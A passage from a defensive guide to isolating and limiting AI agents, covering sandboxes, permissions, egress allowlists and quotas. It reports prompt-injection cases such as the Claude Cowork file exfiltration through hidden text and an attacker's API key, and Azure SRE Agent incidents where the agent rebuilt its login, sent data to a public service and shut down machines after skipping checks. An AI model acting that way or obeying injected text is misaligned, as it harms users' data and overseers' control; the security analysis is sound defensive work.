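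The Kubernetes project's Agent Sandbox software handles the last two steps. Red Hat, which sells a version of it, describes how it works. The operator writes a template that specifies each sandbox's software and network rules, and the warm pool starts a set number of sandboxes from it. When a session begins, the agent platform submits a claim. The warm pool provides a waiting sandbox within milliseconds and starts a replacement. An example in the *Agent Sandbox* documentation keeps two small virtual machines waiting. The operator pays for them while they sit idle, and if five sessions begin at once, three have to wait for a normal start.

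Loading software libraries and data can also take longer than starting the sandbox itself. *Readie* (2026) reduces this delay by saving snapshots of a sandbox's memory with the libraries already loaded. For each script, it picks the smallest snapshot that holds most of what the script needs and makes an isolated copy. In a test on 15,000 scripts, this reduced both the start-up delay and the total time.

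Agent Sandbox doesn't provide strong isolation by itself. Without the runtime setting in the third step, an agent's code runs directly on the node's kernel. Red Hat tested malicious code of the kind an injected prompt might produce. In a standard sandbox, the code escaped and reached the cluster's secrets, but with Kata Containers it stayed inside the virtual machine. Red Hat also sells the Kata option, so this isn't independent evidence, but the result is what one would expect from sharing a kernel.

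The retailer should also check what its tests cover. AWS supplies a test for its version of the pool. The test checks that an agent can install a package, call a model and run code, and that the network rules block a forbidden name and a forbidden address. gVisor isn't available on the more automated form of Amazon's Kubernetes service, so the test there uses an ordinary container and checks for the same five results. A pass shows that the network rules work, but not whether the agent shares a kernel with its neighbours.

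Podala Narasimha gives no measurements for the architecture, so the support for each layer comes from how the mechanisms work and from tests of individual parts, such as Maiti's figures for gVisor. Podala Narasimha also describes Amazon's service as having no managed sandbox runtime, which was true until Nitro Sandboxes arrived a month later.

### Three designs at Anthropic

Anthropic uses a different boundary in each of three products, depending on where the agent's code runs and how well users can judge what it does. On the claude.ai website, code runs on Anthropic's servers in short-lived gVisor containers. No user's computer is at risk, so the boundary has to protect Anthropic's systems and isolate customers from one another. Users don't have to approve anything, but Claude has no lasting workspace and can't reach the files on their computers.

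Claude Code needs those files because it works on programs stored on a developer's machine. It uses process sandboxes (Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux), which add little delay. When a command needs to go beyond the sandbox, the user is usually a developer who can read it and judge the risk. But a privileged process outside the sandbox decides for each command whether to apply it, so a persuasive injected prompt or a careless approval can get a command run with no sandbox.

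Claude Cowork is for office workers, who can't be expected to judge a line of shell code. Anthropic gave it a virtual machine that can see only the folder the user selects and a settings folder. In the first version, the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, and nothing outside could grant it an exception. But if the virtual machine failed to start, the product stopped working. Anthropic then moved the agent's loop outside, so that Claude could help the user fix the fault, but kept running the agent's code inside. Anthropic judges that this made little difference to security, since the virtual machine still controls which files and network the code can reach.

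Anthropic also moved locally installed connectors, which link Claude to other programs, out of the virtual machine because some of them have to work with databases on the user's computer and couldn't do so from inside. Administrators now have to treat each connector like any other software they install, because the virtual machine no longer isolates it.

The established components held up across these products. The part that failed was a network filter Anthropic had written itself, which let Cowork's files out through an approved destination. This is a reason for the retailer to use an existing runtime instead of writing its own, although one company's experience isn't a controlled comparison.

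Anthropic's business customers noticed that Cowork's virtual machine limited their security monitoring. Many companies run software on every computer to watch for suspicious activity. This software could detect that the virtual machine was running, but the boundary that contained Claude also prevented the software from monitoring anything inside. Anthropic now lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, which it concedes is not the same as live monitoring.

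Podala Narasimha's design may have the same problem. It uses a monitoring tool in the node's kernel to kill any sandboxed program that tries to open a service token. If the sandbox is a virtual machine, the sandbox's own kernel handles that attempt, and the node's tool may not identify which program made it. The retailer would have to either run a monitor inside each sandbox, where a hijacked agent might disable it, or record activity where requests leave the sandbox. Airlock's supervisor records activity where requests leave, but it can't detect computations that never touch a file or the network.

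### Between pools and between agents

The boundary around a pool can differ in strength from the boundaries between the agents inside it. The retailer's analytics and inbox agents share the restricted pool. If they run in ordinary containers on the same node, an attacker who hijacks the inbox agent needs only one kernel flaw to reach the sales data. The refund agent is safer because it runs on other nodes, which the attacker could reach only over the network or through the cluster's control system. If each restricted agent has its own virtual machine, the attacker needs a hypervisor flaw to reach even the analytics agent.

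Strong isolation is hard to provide for many agents at once. Bodea and colleagues found that a confidential virtual machine took about 18 seconds to start, and AMD's version allows only about 500 per physical machine. They simulated 10,000 agents handling about a million requests. When each agent had its own confidential virtual machine, the slowest 1% of requests waited at least 38 seconds to be scheduled, more than 20 times as long as with containers.

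Omega puts many agents inside one confidential machine. The processor supports several privilege levels within that machine. A trusted monitor runs at the highest level, the software that manages the agents at the next, and the agents at the lowest. Omega starts an agent in about 0.1 seconds, and agents can exchange messages three to seven times faster than in the baseline systems because they share memory. The hardware keeps the agents away from the management software, but the agents all run at the same privilege level, so a software sandbox has to keep them apart from one another. The prototype didn't yet use the hardware privilege levels, and the speed tests don't show that the finished isolation works. The researchers estimated that switching between levels would add at most 0.03% to the time a task takes.

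The retailer has two restricted agents, so it can afford a virtual machine for each. An operator with thousands might give a separate virtual machine only to agents that run code or read strangers' messages, and put several low-risk agents in one machine if they work with the same data.

### Shared services as paths between agents

An agent can pass a message across a boundary without breaking it if agents on both sides use the same service. Suppose the inbox agent and the refund agent run in different clusters, but both use the retailer's ticket system. The inbox agent reads a hostile email and saves a draft reply to the customer's ticket. The refund agent later opens the ticket and reads the draft, which contains an instruction to pay the maximum refund. The attacker's text has moved from the restricted pool to the trusted one, even though each agent used the ticket system as intended.

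The same route works between two agents in one pool, even if each has its own virtual machine. It can also carry software. If one agent can put a modified package in a store that another installs its tools from, the first agent's code runs with the second agent's permissions. A shared package store provided such a route in the 2026 break-out at OpenAI.

Anthropic came close to creating such a path by accident. After the exercise in which Claude sent out cloud credentials, staff posted the working prompt in the company's Slack to discuss it. Someone then pointed out that some internal agents read Slack. The team added a distinctive string to the thread so that it would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

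Maiti describes a two-week study by Shapira and colleagues in which an outsider persuaded an agent to help write a shared "constitution" and keep a link to it in its memory file. The outsider later edited the document to add instructions disguised as holidays. The agent then tried to shut down other agents, removed people from a chat server and sent unauthorised emails. A stronger virtual machine would not have prevented this, because the agent fetched the instructions through a route it was allowed to use. Abdollahi and colleagues likewise exclude misuse of authorised remote services from Airlock's guarantees.

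The most reliable remedy is to give each pool its own copy of any service that its agents can write to. Agents in the same pool may also need separate copies, or at least separate areas that the others can't read. If pools have to share a service, giving untrusted agents read-only access prevents them from leaving anything there directly. The retailer could store the inbox agent's drafts in a separate system that only staff can open, and copy a reply into the customer's ticket once someone has checked it.

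## Narrowing what an agent may do and see

A virtual machine limits what an agent can break into, but not how the agent uses the access its operator gave it. Operators can limit that access by restricting which actions the agent may take, which data it can see, and where it can send data. They sometimes substitute one of these restrictions for another, and the retailer's inbox agent shows why this fails.

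Suppose the retailer restricts only actions, so the agent can read but can't change anything. The agent can still read the whole customer table and open web pages, because fetching a page counts as reading. An attacker can send an email instructing the agent to fetch a page from the attacker's server, with a customer's details in the page's address. If the agent complies, the server records the address.

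If the retailer restricts only data, the agent sees just the email it is handling. An attacker can steal little from it, but if the agent has a refund tool, the attacker can send an email instructing it to refund any order they name.

If the retailer's only restriction is that the agent can contact nothing but the model provider and the retailer's own systems, a hostile email can still make the agent change delivery addresses in the order system. It can also make the agent email the customer list to the attacker, because the mail server is one of the retailer's own systems.

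*NOMOS* (2026) describes a system that turns a written policy into checks on each tool call. It was tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides malicious instructions in ordinary banking, travel and office tasks. Without the checks, 44–47% of the banking attacks succeeded against two models. With the checks, none of the attacks that the benchmark counts got a harmful banking action through. But the policy still allowed injected instructions to divert some payments to payees the user already had, and it allowed one agent in a travel task to email the user's passport and card numbers to an address the user had mentioned.

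### Whose permissions an agent uses

Each agent needs its own identity, meaning an account that no person or other agent uses. The retailer can then withdraw one agent's access without affecting the others, and can tell from its logs which agent did what.

Credentials should also expire quickly. Maiti found 12 keys in one agent's start-up file at the healthcare company, including credentials for GitHub and AWS. A thief could use such a key until it expired or someone revoked it. Maiti's design moves the keys into a separate container beside each agent, which adds the right key to each request so that the agent never holds one. CyberScoop reports that the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend short-lived credentials and a cryptographically secured identity for each agent.

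When an agent works for a person, it should have only the permissions that both of them hold. If A is the set of things the agent may do and U is the set of things the user may do, the agent's effective permissions are

A ∩ U.

Suppose the analytics agent may query sales in every region, but a store manager may see only sales in the north. When the manager asks a question, the agent should be able to query only the north. Otherwise the manager could use the agent's wider access to see other regions, which is Hardy's confused deputy problem again. Podala Narasimha enforces this rule with a gateway between the agent and its tools. The gateway exchanges the user's login token for a narrower one that names both the user and the agent, and each tool checks the rights of both.

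The intersection does little against prompt injection, because the attacker's text may reach an agent working for someone senior. If the inbox agent runs on behalf of the head of customer service, U includes every order. The retailer has to add a third set to the intersection, the rights of whoever wrote the email, which is David C's rule from earlier. A scheduled job has no requesting user, so A is its only limit and has to be narrow.

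### Read-only by default

Podala Narasimha gives agents read access by default, except to stored passwords and tokens, since reading those leads directly to more privileges. The design adds a tier between reading and acting, in which the agent proposes a change and a person reviews it.

An operator might instead give an agent several tools and rely on it to pick the least powerful one that works. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tested this in 544 simulated scenarios. Each scenario offered three low-privilege and three high-privilege tools, any of which could do the job. The low-privilege tools sometimes returned temporary errors, such as a lost connection. Six of the 11 models used a high-privilege tool unnecessarily in more than 30% of scenarios.

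Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%, and newer models may do better. But errors made even these models more likely to choose a high-privilege tool. GPT-5.2 did so immediately in 5 scenarios, after trying one low-privilege tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. An agent is therefore most likely to overreach when something is already going wrong, which is a good reason to withhold the high-privilege tool altogether.

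### Scaling a service, but not to zero

Some permissions are safe for most values and disastrous for one. Since Kubernetes roles can't allow scaling while forbidding zero copies, Podala Narasimha adds an admission rule, which the cluster's control system applies to a change before saving it. Suppose the retailer's checkout service has six copies and an agent asks for none:

1. The control system checks the agent's role, which allows it to change the number of copies.
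2. It checks whether the rule applies. The rule covers attempts to create, change or delete the two main kinds of long-running service, and only by accounts in the agents' namespace.
3. It tests three conditions. The target must be outside the control system's and the agents' own namespaces, the request must not be a deletion, and the number of copies, if the request gives one, must be above zero.
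4. The request fails the last condition, so the control system refuses it, records the attempt and tells the agent why. A request for two copies would pass.

The rule still works if an attacker steals the agent's token and bypasses the gateway. If the control system can't evaluate the rule, it refuses the request.

The rule, which Podala Narasimha offers as an illustration and hasn't tested, has gaps. An agent could still cut the checkout service to one copy, which on the busiest day of the year could be nearly as bad as none. It could also keep all six copies and switch them to broken software. The rule accepts requests that give no number, and some Kubernetes interfaces omit a field when its value is zero. A request for zero copies could then look like one with no number, so the retailer should test every way of changing the count. In the same design, agents normally act through tool servers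 with their own accounts, so the rule has to cover those accounts too.

Whether an action is safe can also depend on what the agent has already read. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to refund whoever sent them money last week. A list of allowed tools would have to include the payment tool, and a hijacked agent could then pay any amount to anyone. Sapien, a system from Google, writes a policy for each task before the agent reads any outside content. For the refund, the policy would require the agent to read the transaction history first, then allow a payment only if the recipient appears there as a sender and the amount appears there too.

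The researchers assumed the agent was fully hijacked and checked which attacks the policies would still permit. The policies ruled out 93–95% of attacks on AgentDojo and 62–85% on Toolathlon, a benchmark with longer tasks. On Toolathlon, they stopped about twice as many attacks as lists of allowed tools did. A vague request still produces a broad policy.

### What penetration testers found

*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes two tests that IBM researchers ran on commercial agent products in 2025. One product was an assistant that fixed bugs in code repositories. It could run only approved commands, with some risky options banned, but several of those commands had little-known features that could start other programs. An outsider needed only to file a bug report with instructions hidden in it. Once a developer asked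 the assistant to look at the report, the outsider could run any program on the assistant's server.

The other restrictions were missing too. The server could connect to any outside address and had access to stored copies of other customers' repositories. The development team had reasoned that a developer who assigned a bug to the assistant consented to whatever it did. But the developer couldn't see the hidden instructions, because the website didn't display them.

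The second product let customers build their own agents and run Python code. It also allowed unrestricted outgoing traffic, and files from one session could remain in the next. Existing security monitoring missed this kind of activity because it came from a trusted internal service. Two tests are too few to tell how common these faults are, but both products had been through the stricter reviews that companies use for commercial software.

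### AgentBound

A list of approved commands relies on predicting what each command will do. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) instead limits the files and addresses a tool can reach, whatever commands it runs. Agents often get their tools from Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers, programs that follow a standard for connecting agents to tools. Many of these servers run with all the permissions of the user who started them.

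AgentBound gives each server a manifest, a file that lists the types of access it needs, such as reading files or using the network. The idea comes from Android's app permissions. When the server starts, the user narrows each type to a particular folder or web address, and a container blocks everything else. The server's code doesn't need to change.

The researchers used language models to draft manifests for 296 popular servers. They sent 96 drafts to the servers' developers and reported an accuracy of 80.9%, but about three-quarters of the developers never replied, and the figure seems to rest on 17 acceptances and 4 rejections. In a more convincing check, two of the researchers wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers, and the drafts agreed with them on 787 of 816 decisions (96.4%). Most of the errors left out access that the researchers thought a server needed, which would break a tool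 but not expose anything.

To test the container, the researchers wrote a server that steals a user's private login key. When they blocked only the network, the server could read the key but couldn't send it. When they also restricted file access, it couldn't read the key at all. AgentBound also stopped attacks that changed files or contacted unapproved addresses.

The container couldn't stop an attack in which a tool's description contained instructions for the agent to redirect cryptocurrency transfers, because the transfer tool used only the access it was supposed to have. The container delayed server startup by at most about 0.4 seconds and each later operation by less than a millisecond.

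### Azure SRE Agent

Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent investigates and repairs faults in cloud services. *Stop restricting the agent. Start restricting its environment* (Mehta and Agarwal, 2026) describes four incidents that led the company to redesign it. None involved an attacker:

- The agent's GitHub token expired during a test. It read its own source code, reconstructed the login process, asked a researcher to complete the login, and saved the new tokens for later.
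- It had no tool for reading a screenshot, so it sent the image to a free text-recognition service on the public internet.
- It found a customer's credential in a code repository and saved it to memory, with a note never to use it.
- It had instructions to shut down virtual machines only after five safety checks. A logging service failed after the third check, and the agent went ahead because it remembered a similar case that had been safe.

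Microsoft concluded that an agent can bypass any control it can inspect or alter. The agent's reasoning and the policy checks now run in a trusted environment, while the code the agent writes runs in a separate small virtual machine. That machine doesn't contain the login code from the first incident, and it can send out only the traffic the policy allows.

The credentials also stay outside the virtual machine. When a program such as git asks for a password, it receives a stand-in called a handle. The program sends the handle with its request to a proxy outside the machine. The proxy checks that the handle belongs to the current tool call and hasn't been used before, and that the call may contact this destination and perform this operation. It replaces the handle with a real, short-lived credential only if every check passes.

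The other two incidents are harder to prevent. A tool may legitimately return data that contains a password, so Microsoft is piloting a filter that removes secrets before the model sees them. To prevent another wrongful shutdown, the company lets the agent read freely but blocks deletions and requires a person to approve every change. It is building a separate check that would let low-risk changes through, based on the operation, its target and the evidence for it.

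Microsoft also applies the intersection rule to memory. When several employees share one agent, a junior user could teach it a habit that it later follows when working for an administrator. The user's role therefore determines which memories the agent can read or change, as well as which tools and credentials it gets.

Microsoft reports no measurements from before and after the redesign, and it is still finding gaps. In one case, the agent could still perform a blocked action by a different route that skipped the check. Customers should also check their own settings, because Microsoft's *Network integration* guide lists unrestricted outgoing traffic as the default, although the guide may describe an earlier version of the product.

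### Restricting the data

A column filter removes fields, such as names, from every record. A row filter removes whole records, such as orders from other regions. Operators often apply both through a view, a saved query that looks like a table to the agent.

The remaining data can still identify people. If only one person in a village bought a wheelchair in March, the postcode, product and date are enough for a neighbour to recognise them. Showing only totals can still reveal what one person spent. If 40 customers in a district spent £9,000 and the 39 who live outside Mill Lane spent £8,700, the customer in Mill Lane must have spent £300, even though both totals cover large groups. A cap on queries slows such subtraction but doesn't prevent it.

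Error messages can also reveal rows that a filter hides if the agent can add records. An agent that tries to register an email address and gets a "duplicate" error learns that the address belongs to a customer, even if it can't see the customer's record.

A masked copy replaces sensitive values with substitutes. If each customer always gets the same substitute, the agent can study repeat purchases, but a long purchase history may reveal who the customer is. Some operators mask values with a hash, a fixed scrambling of the original, but an attacker with a list of email addresses can apply the same hash to each one and look for matches. Masking also tends to miss names that customers type into gift messages and delivery notes. The retailer should leave these fields out of the analytics agent's copy, which also removes a route for injected instructions.

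A read replica is a copy of the live database that receives its updates and accepts only queries. An agent can't change live data through it, and running heavy queries on it puts less strain on the live database. But the replica holds every name and address in the original, so it needs the same filters.

A disposable branch is a temporary copy of the database that the agent can change and the operator later discards. It suits an agent that needs to test a repair. The branch exposes everything the live database does unless the operator creates it from masked data. A forgotten branch may also keep records that a customer has since asked the retailer to delete. If the database sends a confirmation email whenever an order changes, a branch may email real customers.

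### The approved address that leaked files

An egress allowlist specifies the outside addresses an agent may contact and blocks the rest. It has to cover name lookups as well as connections. The example in Podala Narasimha's design lets an agent look up any name on the internet, so an attacker who runs the lookup server for a domain can receive data hidden in the names the agent looks up.

Even a complete list can fail, as the Claude Cowork leak showed. In January 2026, two days after Anthropic released Cowork, the security company PromptArmor published *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*. In its demonstration, a user gives Cowork a folder of confidential property documents, then uploads a Word file that supposedly contains instructions for analysing them, like those people share online. The file also contains hidden instructions in white, one-point text.

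When the user asks for an analysis, Claude reads the file and follows the hidden instructions. It runs a command that uploads the largest document to Anthropic's file storage using the attacker's API key, so the document ends up in the attacker's account, where the attacker can ask Claude about it. The stolen document contained financial figures and parts of social security numbers. Cowork never asked the user for approval.

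The demonstration used Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. PromptArmor also stole customer records through the same route with Claude Opus 4.5, which resists injection better. The researcher Johann Rehberger had earlier found the flaw in claude.ai chat. According to PromptArmor, Anthropic had acknowledged the flaw but not fixed it.

After the leak, Anthropic concluded that each entry on its allowlist is a "capability grant" for every function at the listed address, which in this case included uploads to any Anthropic account. It had previously thought of the allowlist as a list of safe destinations.

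Anthropic's fix is a filter inside the virtual machine that accepts only requests with that machine's own session token. Anthropic's servers can't do this check because requests from Cowork look the same as any other customer's. Running the filter inside the machine is a weakness by Microsoft's standard, since an agent that took over the whole machine could try to disable the filter.

Other allowlists may have the same flaw. Maiti lets some agents reach GitHub and others reach Slack and Telegram. Attackers can open accounts on all three, so a list of domains alone wouldn't stop an agent from sending data to an attacker's account. A proxy would also have to check the account and the operation, as Microsoft's does.

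### Permissions for the retailer's agents

With all three restrictions in place, the retailer's permissions might look like this. The refund limits are illustrative.

| Agent | Whose rights also limit it | Actions | Visible data | Destinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analytics | The employee asking | Run read-only queries and write reports | Masked sales data without free text, limited to rows the employee may see | The model |
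| Inbox | The email's sender | Save a draft for staff to review | The email in hand | The model |
| Refund | The customer who placed the order | Refund up to £200 to the original payment card | That customer's order, delivery and payment status | The model and the payment company's refund function |

"The model" here means one function at the provider's address, called with the retailer's own key. File uploads stay blocked. The provider still receives everything in the agent's context, so the retailer has to trust the provider with it.

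An agent that handles refunds can be restricted to paying them to the original card. An injected instruction can then still trigger a refund that the customer isn't owed, but it can't send the money to a stranger's account.

### How much usefulness this costs

Narrow permissions could leave an agent unable to do its job. The measured cost varies widely with the type of restriction.

Removing irrelevant tools seems to have little effect on how many tasks an agent completes. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) reanalysed AgentDojo results for a version of GPT-4o from 2024. When a model chose the tools relevant to each task before the agent started, 6.5% of attacks succeeded. Without attacks, the agent completed 69.7% of tasks, compared with 67.1% with no defence, but that difference could easily be chance because there were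 only 76 tasks. A classifier that looked for injected instructions reduced attacks to a similar 7.9%, but task completion fell to 42.1%. Sapien's more detailed policies also kept completion within a few percentage points of an unrestricted agent's.

Strict control over how information flows reduces task completion much more. *SPA* (2026) tested a system that stops an agent from using untrusted text in a sensitive action. The control cut task completion from 53% to 29%. Four attacks succeeded without it, and none of 949 succeeded with it. The check stopped about half of all runs. Many ordinary tasks require what it forbids, such as reading an account number from an invoice and then paying that account.

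These results come from different models and tests, so they can't be ranked precisely. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that the field has no agreed way to evaluate such restrictions. It calls for measuring not only attacks prevented but also wrongly refused requests, delay and the burden on users.

Complicated rules also cause mistakes. Eykholt and colleagues examined OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant whose permissions can be set for the whole system, an agent, a session or a tool. They found the resulting policies hard to understand, and warned that users may weaken the protections or write rules that don't do what they intended.

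An operator can recover some of the lost usefulness by adding a narrow tool. In the retailer's case, many customers write to ask where their parcel is, and an inbox agent that sees only the email can't answer. The retailer could add a lookup tool that returns only the delivery status of orders placed from the sender's email address, without giving the agent access to the order database. Senders can forge their addresses, so the reply should go only to the address on file. Someone who impersonates a customer would then learn nothing, though the real customer would receive an unexpected delivery update.

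## Quotas and query limits

The parcel lookup tool reveals little on any one call, but an inbox agent stuck in a loop could call it ten thousand times in an afternoon and slow down the order database. Permissions don't prevent this, but quotas can. An operator usually needs several, because each leaves a gap. The retailer might set these for its analytics agent (all values are illustrative):

| Limit on | Value | What the agent could still do |
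|---|---|---|
| Rate | 2 queries a second, in bursts of up to 20; 500 a day | Start slow queries faster than the database can finish them |
| Concurrency | 4 queries at once | Occupy all four slots all day |
| Duration | 60 seconds a query | Send the same slow query again and again |
| Data scanned | 200 GB a day | Join three copies of a small table, which reads little but can take hours to compute |
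| Rows returned | 1,000 a query | Ask for the next 1,000 |
| Memory | 1 GB in its sandbox | Keep the processor busy |
| Model tokens | 100,000 a minute, shared with the inbox agent | Carry on all night |
| Money | £20 a day | Spend it all on one pointless question |
| Agents started | 5 helpers at once | Start another each time one finishes |

Limits work better together. A cap of 500 queries a day does little to limit the load if one query can run for hours. With the 60-second limit on each query as well, the agent can use at most 500 minutes of query time a day.

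A cap on model calls is a poor substitute for a cap on tokens, because each call sends the whole context again. If every turn adds 2,000 tokens, the first call sends 2,000 and the fiftieth sends 100,000, which is the restricted pool's entire allowance for that minute. The 50 calls together send 2.55 million. A cap on tokens per minute can't replace a budget either, because at 100,000 a minute the pool could use 144 million tokens a day, which would cost £288 at an illustrative £2 per million.

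### The token bucket

The usual way to limit a rate is with a token bucket. The bucket holds up to b tokens, which are permits and unrelated to the text tokens a model reads. It gains r tokens each second, and any that don't fit are lost. Each request uses one token, and if the bucket is empty, the request waits or fails. *General Characterization Parameters for Integrated Service Network Elements* (Shenker and Wroclawski, 1997), an internet standard, uses the same two numbers to describe network traffic.

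In any period of t seconds, an agent can use the permits already in the bucket, which are at most b, and those that arrive during the period, which are at most rt. The number of requests is therefore at most

b + rt.

With r = 2 and b = 20, the analytics agent can send at most 20 + 2 × 60 = 140 queries in a minute. The burst allowance helps because an agent may send several queries together and then spend time on the results. If the retailer instead required half a second between queries, the last of 20 queries sent together would wait almost ten seconds, even if the agent had been idle beforehand.

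The same bucket would allow 172,820 queries in a day, so the table includes a daily cap. *Token Bucket Rate Limiting*, a chapter of a university networking textbook, describes a similar arrangement with two buckets, a shallow one that controls the peak rate and a deeper, slower one that controls the average.

Some products, such as the analytics database ClickHouse, instead count requests over a fixed interval and reset the count when the interval ends. Under a cap of 1,000 queries an hour, an agent could send 1,000 just before the reset and another 1,000 just after. A bucket that holds 1,000 permits and gains 1,000 an hour could also let through 2,000 queries in an hour, but no more than about 1,033 in any two minutes.

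The operator must also decide what happens to a request that exceeds the limit. The textbook lists three options: delay it, drop it, or mark it so that other equipment can give it a lower priority. Delay suits an agent's queries because the agent just waits longer for its answer. An agent that gets a refusal may try again at once or look for another way, and Yang, Bu and colleagues found that errors made models more likely to pick a high-privilege tool. A refusal should therefore include the limit and the time when the agent can try again. It is safer to check the quota before a task with several steps begins, because otherwise the refund agent might run out of quota after marking an order as refunded but before paying the customer.

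The limits of separate buckets add up, so forty such agents could send a burst of 800 queries and then 80 a second. If every helper gets its own bucket, an agent can exceed its limit by starting helpers. The retailer could make helpers draw on their parent's bucket, or put one bucket over the whole pool. In either case, it should cap the number of helpers, because each one also takes up memory.

### Why slow queries pile up

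A rate limit controls how often queries start, but the load on a database depends more on how many are running. Little's law connects the two. If queries start at an average rate λ and take an average time W, the average number running at once is

L = λW.

*Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* (Little, 2011) gives a short proof of the law for a period that begins and ends with nothing running. If N queries run during a period of length T and their running times total A, the average number running at once is A/T, the arrival rate is N/T, and the average running time is A/N. Since A/T = (N/T) × (A/N), the average number running equals the arrival rate times the average running time. This holds exactly for any such period, regardless of the order in which the database runs the queries or how unevenly they arrive.

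A rate limit does not cap how many queries run at once. Suppose each of the analytics agent's queries takes 30 seconds. If the agent sends two a second, within its rate limit, an average of 60 are running at once. A full burst at the start could push the number to almost 80. So many queries would probably slow one another down, and if each then took 60 seconds, 120 would be running.

A concurrency limit instead caps L, the number of queries running at once, so slow queries reduce the rate. With four slots and 30-second queries, the agent can start an average of eight queries a minute. If it keeps requesting two a second, the queue grows by 112 queries a minute, so the queue also needs a maximum length. Each query needs a time limit too, since four queries that never finished would block all the slots permanently.

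### How far a quota slows a leak

Suppose an attacker hijacks an agent that can read a table of two million customers. A limit of 1,000 rows per query and 500 queries per day lets the attacker copy 500,000 rows a day, and the whole table in four days. If the agent can read only a view of 10,000 rows, the attacker gets at most 10,000 rows, however many queries the agent runs. That maximum holds only while the view's contents stay the same. A view of today's orders shows different customers each day, so the loss would keep growing.

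A daily cap may also give staff less time to react than it seems to. If its queries were quick, the analytics agent could use all 500 in four minutes at its permitted rate. With a limit of one query a minute, the same theft would take more than eight hours, and somebody might notice it.

An agent can also get around a row limit in the many databases that can join values from thousands of rows into one long piece of text. A single returned row could then contain thousands of email addresses. ClickHouse lets operators cap the size of results in bytes as well as rows, which limits this trick, although no quota does much to protect a secret as short as a single password.

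### Limits sized for people

People pause between queries to read the results, and companies have sized their databases around that pause, according to flashdba's *Your Database Was Sized for Humans. The Bill Arrives When Agents Connect*, a 2026 blog post. Suppose 50 employees each run a one-second query and then spend a minute reading the answer. They start about 0.8 queries a second, so by Little's law an average of fewer than one is running at any moment. Four database connections would normally be enough for all 50 employees, but one agent trying four approaches in parallel could use all four.

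The post includes no measurements. Its claim that agents don't pause at all is also too strong, because a model takes time to choose its next call. But the pause is usually shorter than a person's, and several agents can work on one question.

Liu, Ponnapalli and colleagues (2025), in *Supporting Our AI Overlords*, measured what agents do with a database. The researchers, at Berkeley, gave OpenAI's o3 model 22 tasks that each required data from two separate databases, such as matching customer details in one with user activity in another. The model attempted each task twice, and about half of the 44 attempts gave a correct answer. The researchers then labelled every action by hand:

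| Activity | Average per attempt | With hints |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring tables | 3.44 | 2.95 |
| Exploring particular columns | 3.56 | 2.57 |
| Trying part of the query | 4.28 | 2.71 |
| Trying the whole query | 1.26 | 1.05 |
| All queries | 12.67 | 10.38 |

Only about one query in ten was an attempt at the full answer. The rest mostly helped the model find out what the databases contained, which an employee who uses them every day already knows. A limit of five queries per question would often stop an agent while it was still exploring the databases, though it might seem generous for a person.

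The hints gave the model some of that background, such as which column held the relevant information, and reduced queries by 18%. If the retailer's questions were about as hard as these tasks, the analytics agent's 500 queries a day would cover about 39 questions without hints and 48 with them. To get more answers, describing the columns in the sales database may therefore take fewer resources than raising the quota. The o3 model is no longer current, so the retailer should measure its own agent's query use before relying on these figures.

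Liu and colleagues also tested smaller models on a benchmark of database questions. Allowing more requests, either in parallel or one after another, raised success rates by 14–70%, so operators have a good reason to allow them. But when GPT-4o-mini made 50 independent attempts at each question, the attempts overlapped heavily. After the researchers split the database's plan for each query into steps, distinct steps often made up less than 10–20% of the total.

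A database could save much of this work by storing and reusing partial results. The researchers warn that sharing answers between agents working for different users raises privacy concerns. If the database answered a store manager's question from results it had stored for head office, the manager might see other regions' sales. The retailer would have to store results separately for each set of permissions.

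Agents that test changes need limits on database copies, or branches, too. The paper reports that at Neon, a database company, agents created 20 times as many branches as people did and undid changes 50 times as often.

### Where to set a memory cap

An agent's memory use varies too much for any fixed cap to suit it well. *AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang et al., 2026) reports on 144 runs of Claude Code on 111 programming tasks, using two models and no resource limits. The agent program itself used a steady 185 MB or so. Commands for tasks such as running tests or installing packages raised the total to between 500 MB and 2 GB, usually for only a second or two. In the most extreme run, memory use averaged 264 MB but peaked at 4,060 MB, 15.4 times the average.

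If an operator reserves enough memory for that peak, more than 90% of it is idle on average. A machine with 128 GB has room for only about 32 such agents, although they leave most of its processor capacity unused. If the operator instead sets the cap at the average, the operating system kills the agent during its first burst. A web server can usually just restart, but a killed agent loses the context it has built up over several minutes. A restarted agent may also reach a different solution. When the researchers ran one task three times, it took 402, 222 and 259 seconds and produced three different solutions.

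Past memory use is a poor guide to the right cap. Peak memory ranged from 197 MB to 4 GB across tasks and depended on what a command did. In 85% of the runs with one model and 97% with the other, the agent ran the same test command at least three times in a row. Memory sometimes built up between attempts, so the fifth attempt could exceed a cap that the first had stayed under.

The researchers' answer is AgentCgroup, named after control groups, the Linux feature that limits the resources of a set of processes. It works as follows:

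1. Before a command runs, the agent can declare whether it expects to need a lot of memory.
2. AgentCgroup puts the command in its own control group inside the agent's, so the system can restrict a greedy test suite without touching the agent program.
3. If memory runs short, the kernel delays low-priority work that asks for more. If that isn't enough, it freezes the work. Killing a command is the last resort.
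4. If the kernel does kill a command, the agent receives a message in plain language that gives the peak memory use and suggests a smaller job.

The kernel makes these decisions itself because a separate monitoring program takes tens of milliseconds to respond, which can be too slow for such sudden bursts.

The researchers tested the prototype by replaying three recorded runs at 50 times their original speed, one with high priority and two with low. When the runs shared 1,300 MB of memory, AgentCgroup reduced the high-priority run's 95th-percentile memory-allocation delay by 29%, from 71 to 50 milliseconds. The researchers then cut the total to 1,100 MB, although the runs needed about 1,233 MB together. All three runs finished with AgentCgroup, but without it the system killed one of the low-priority runs.

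The 29% refers to the delay in getting memory, so tasks didn't necessarily finish 29% sooner. Three recordings are a small sample, and a recording can't react to a message, so the test doesn't show whether live agents would choose smaller jobs when told to.

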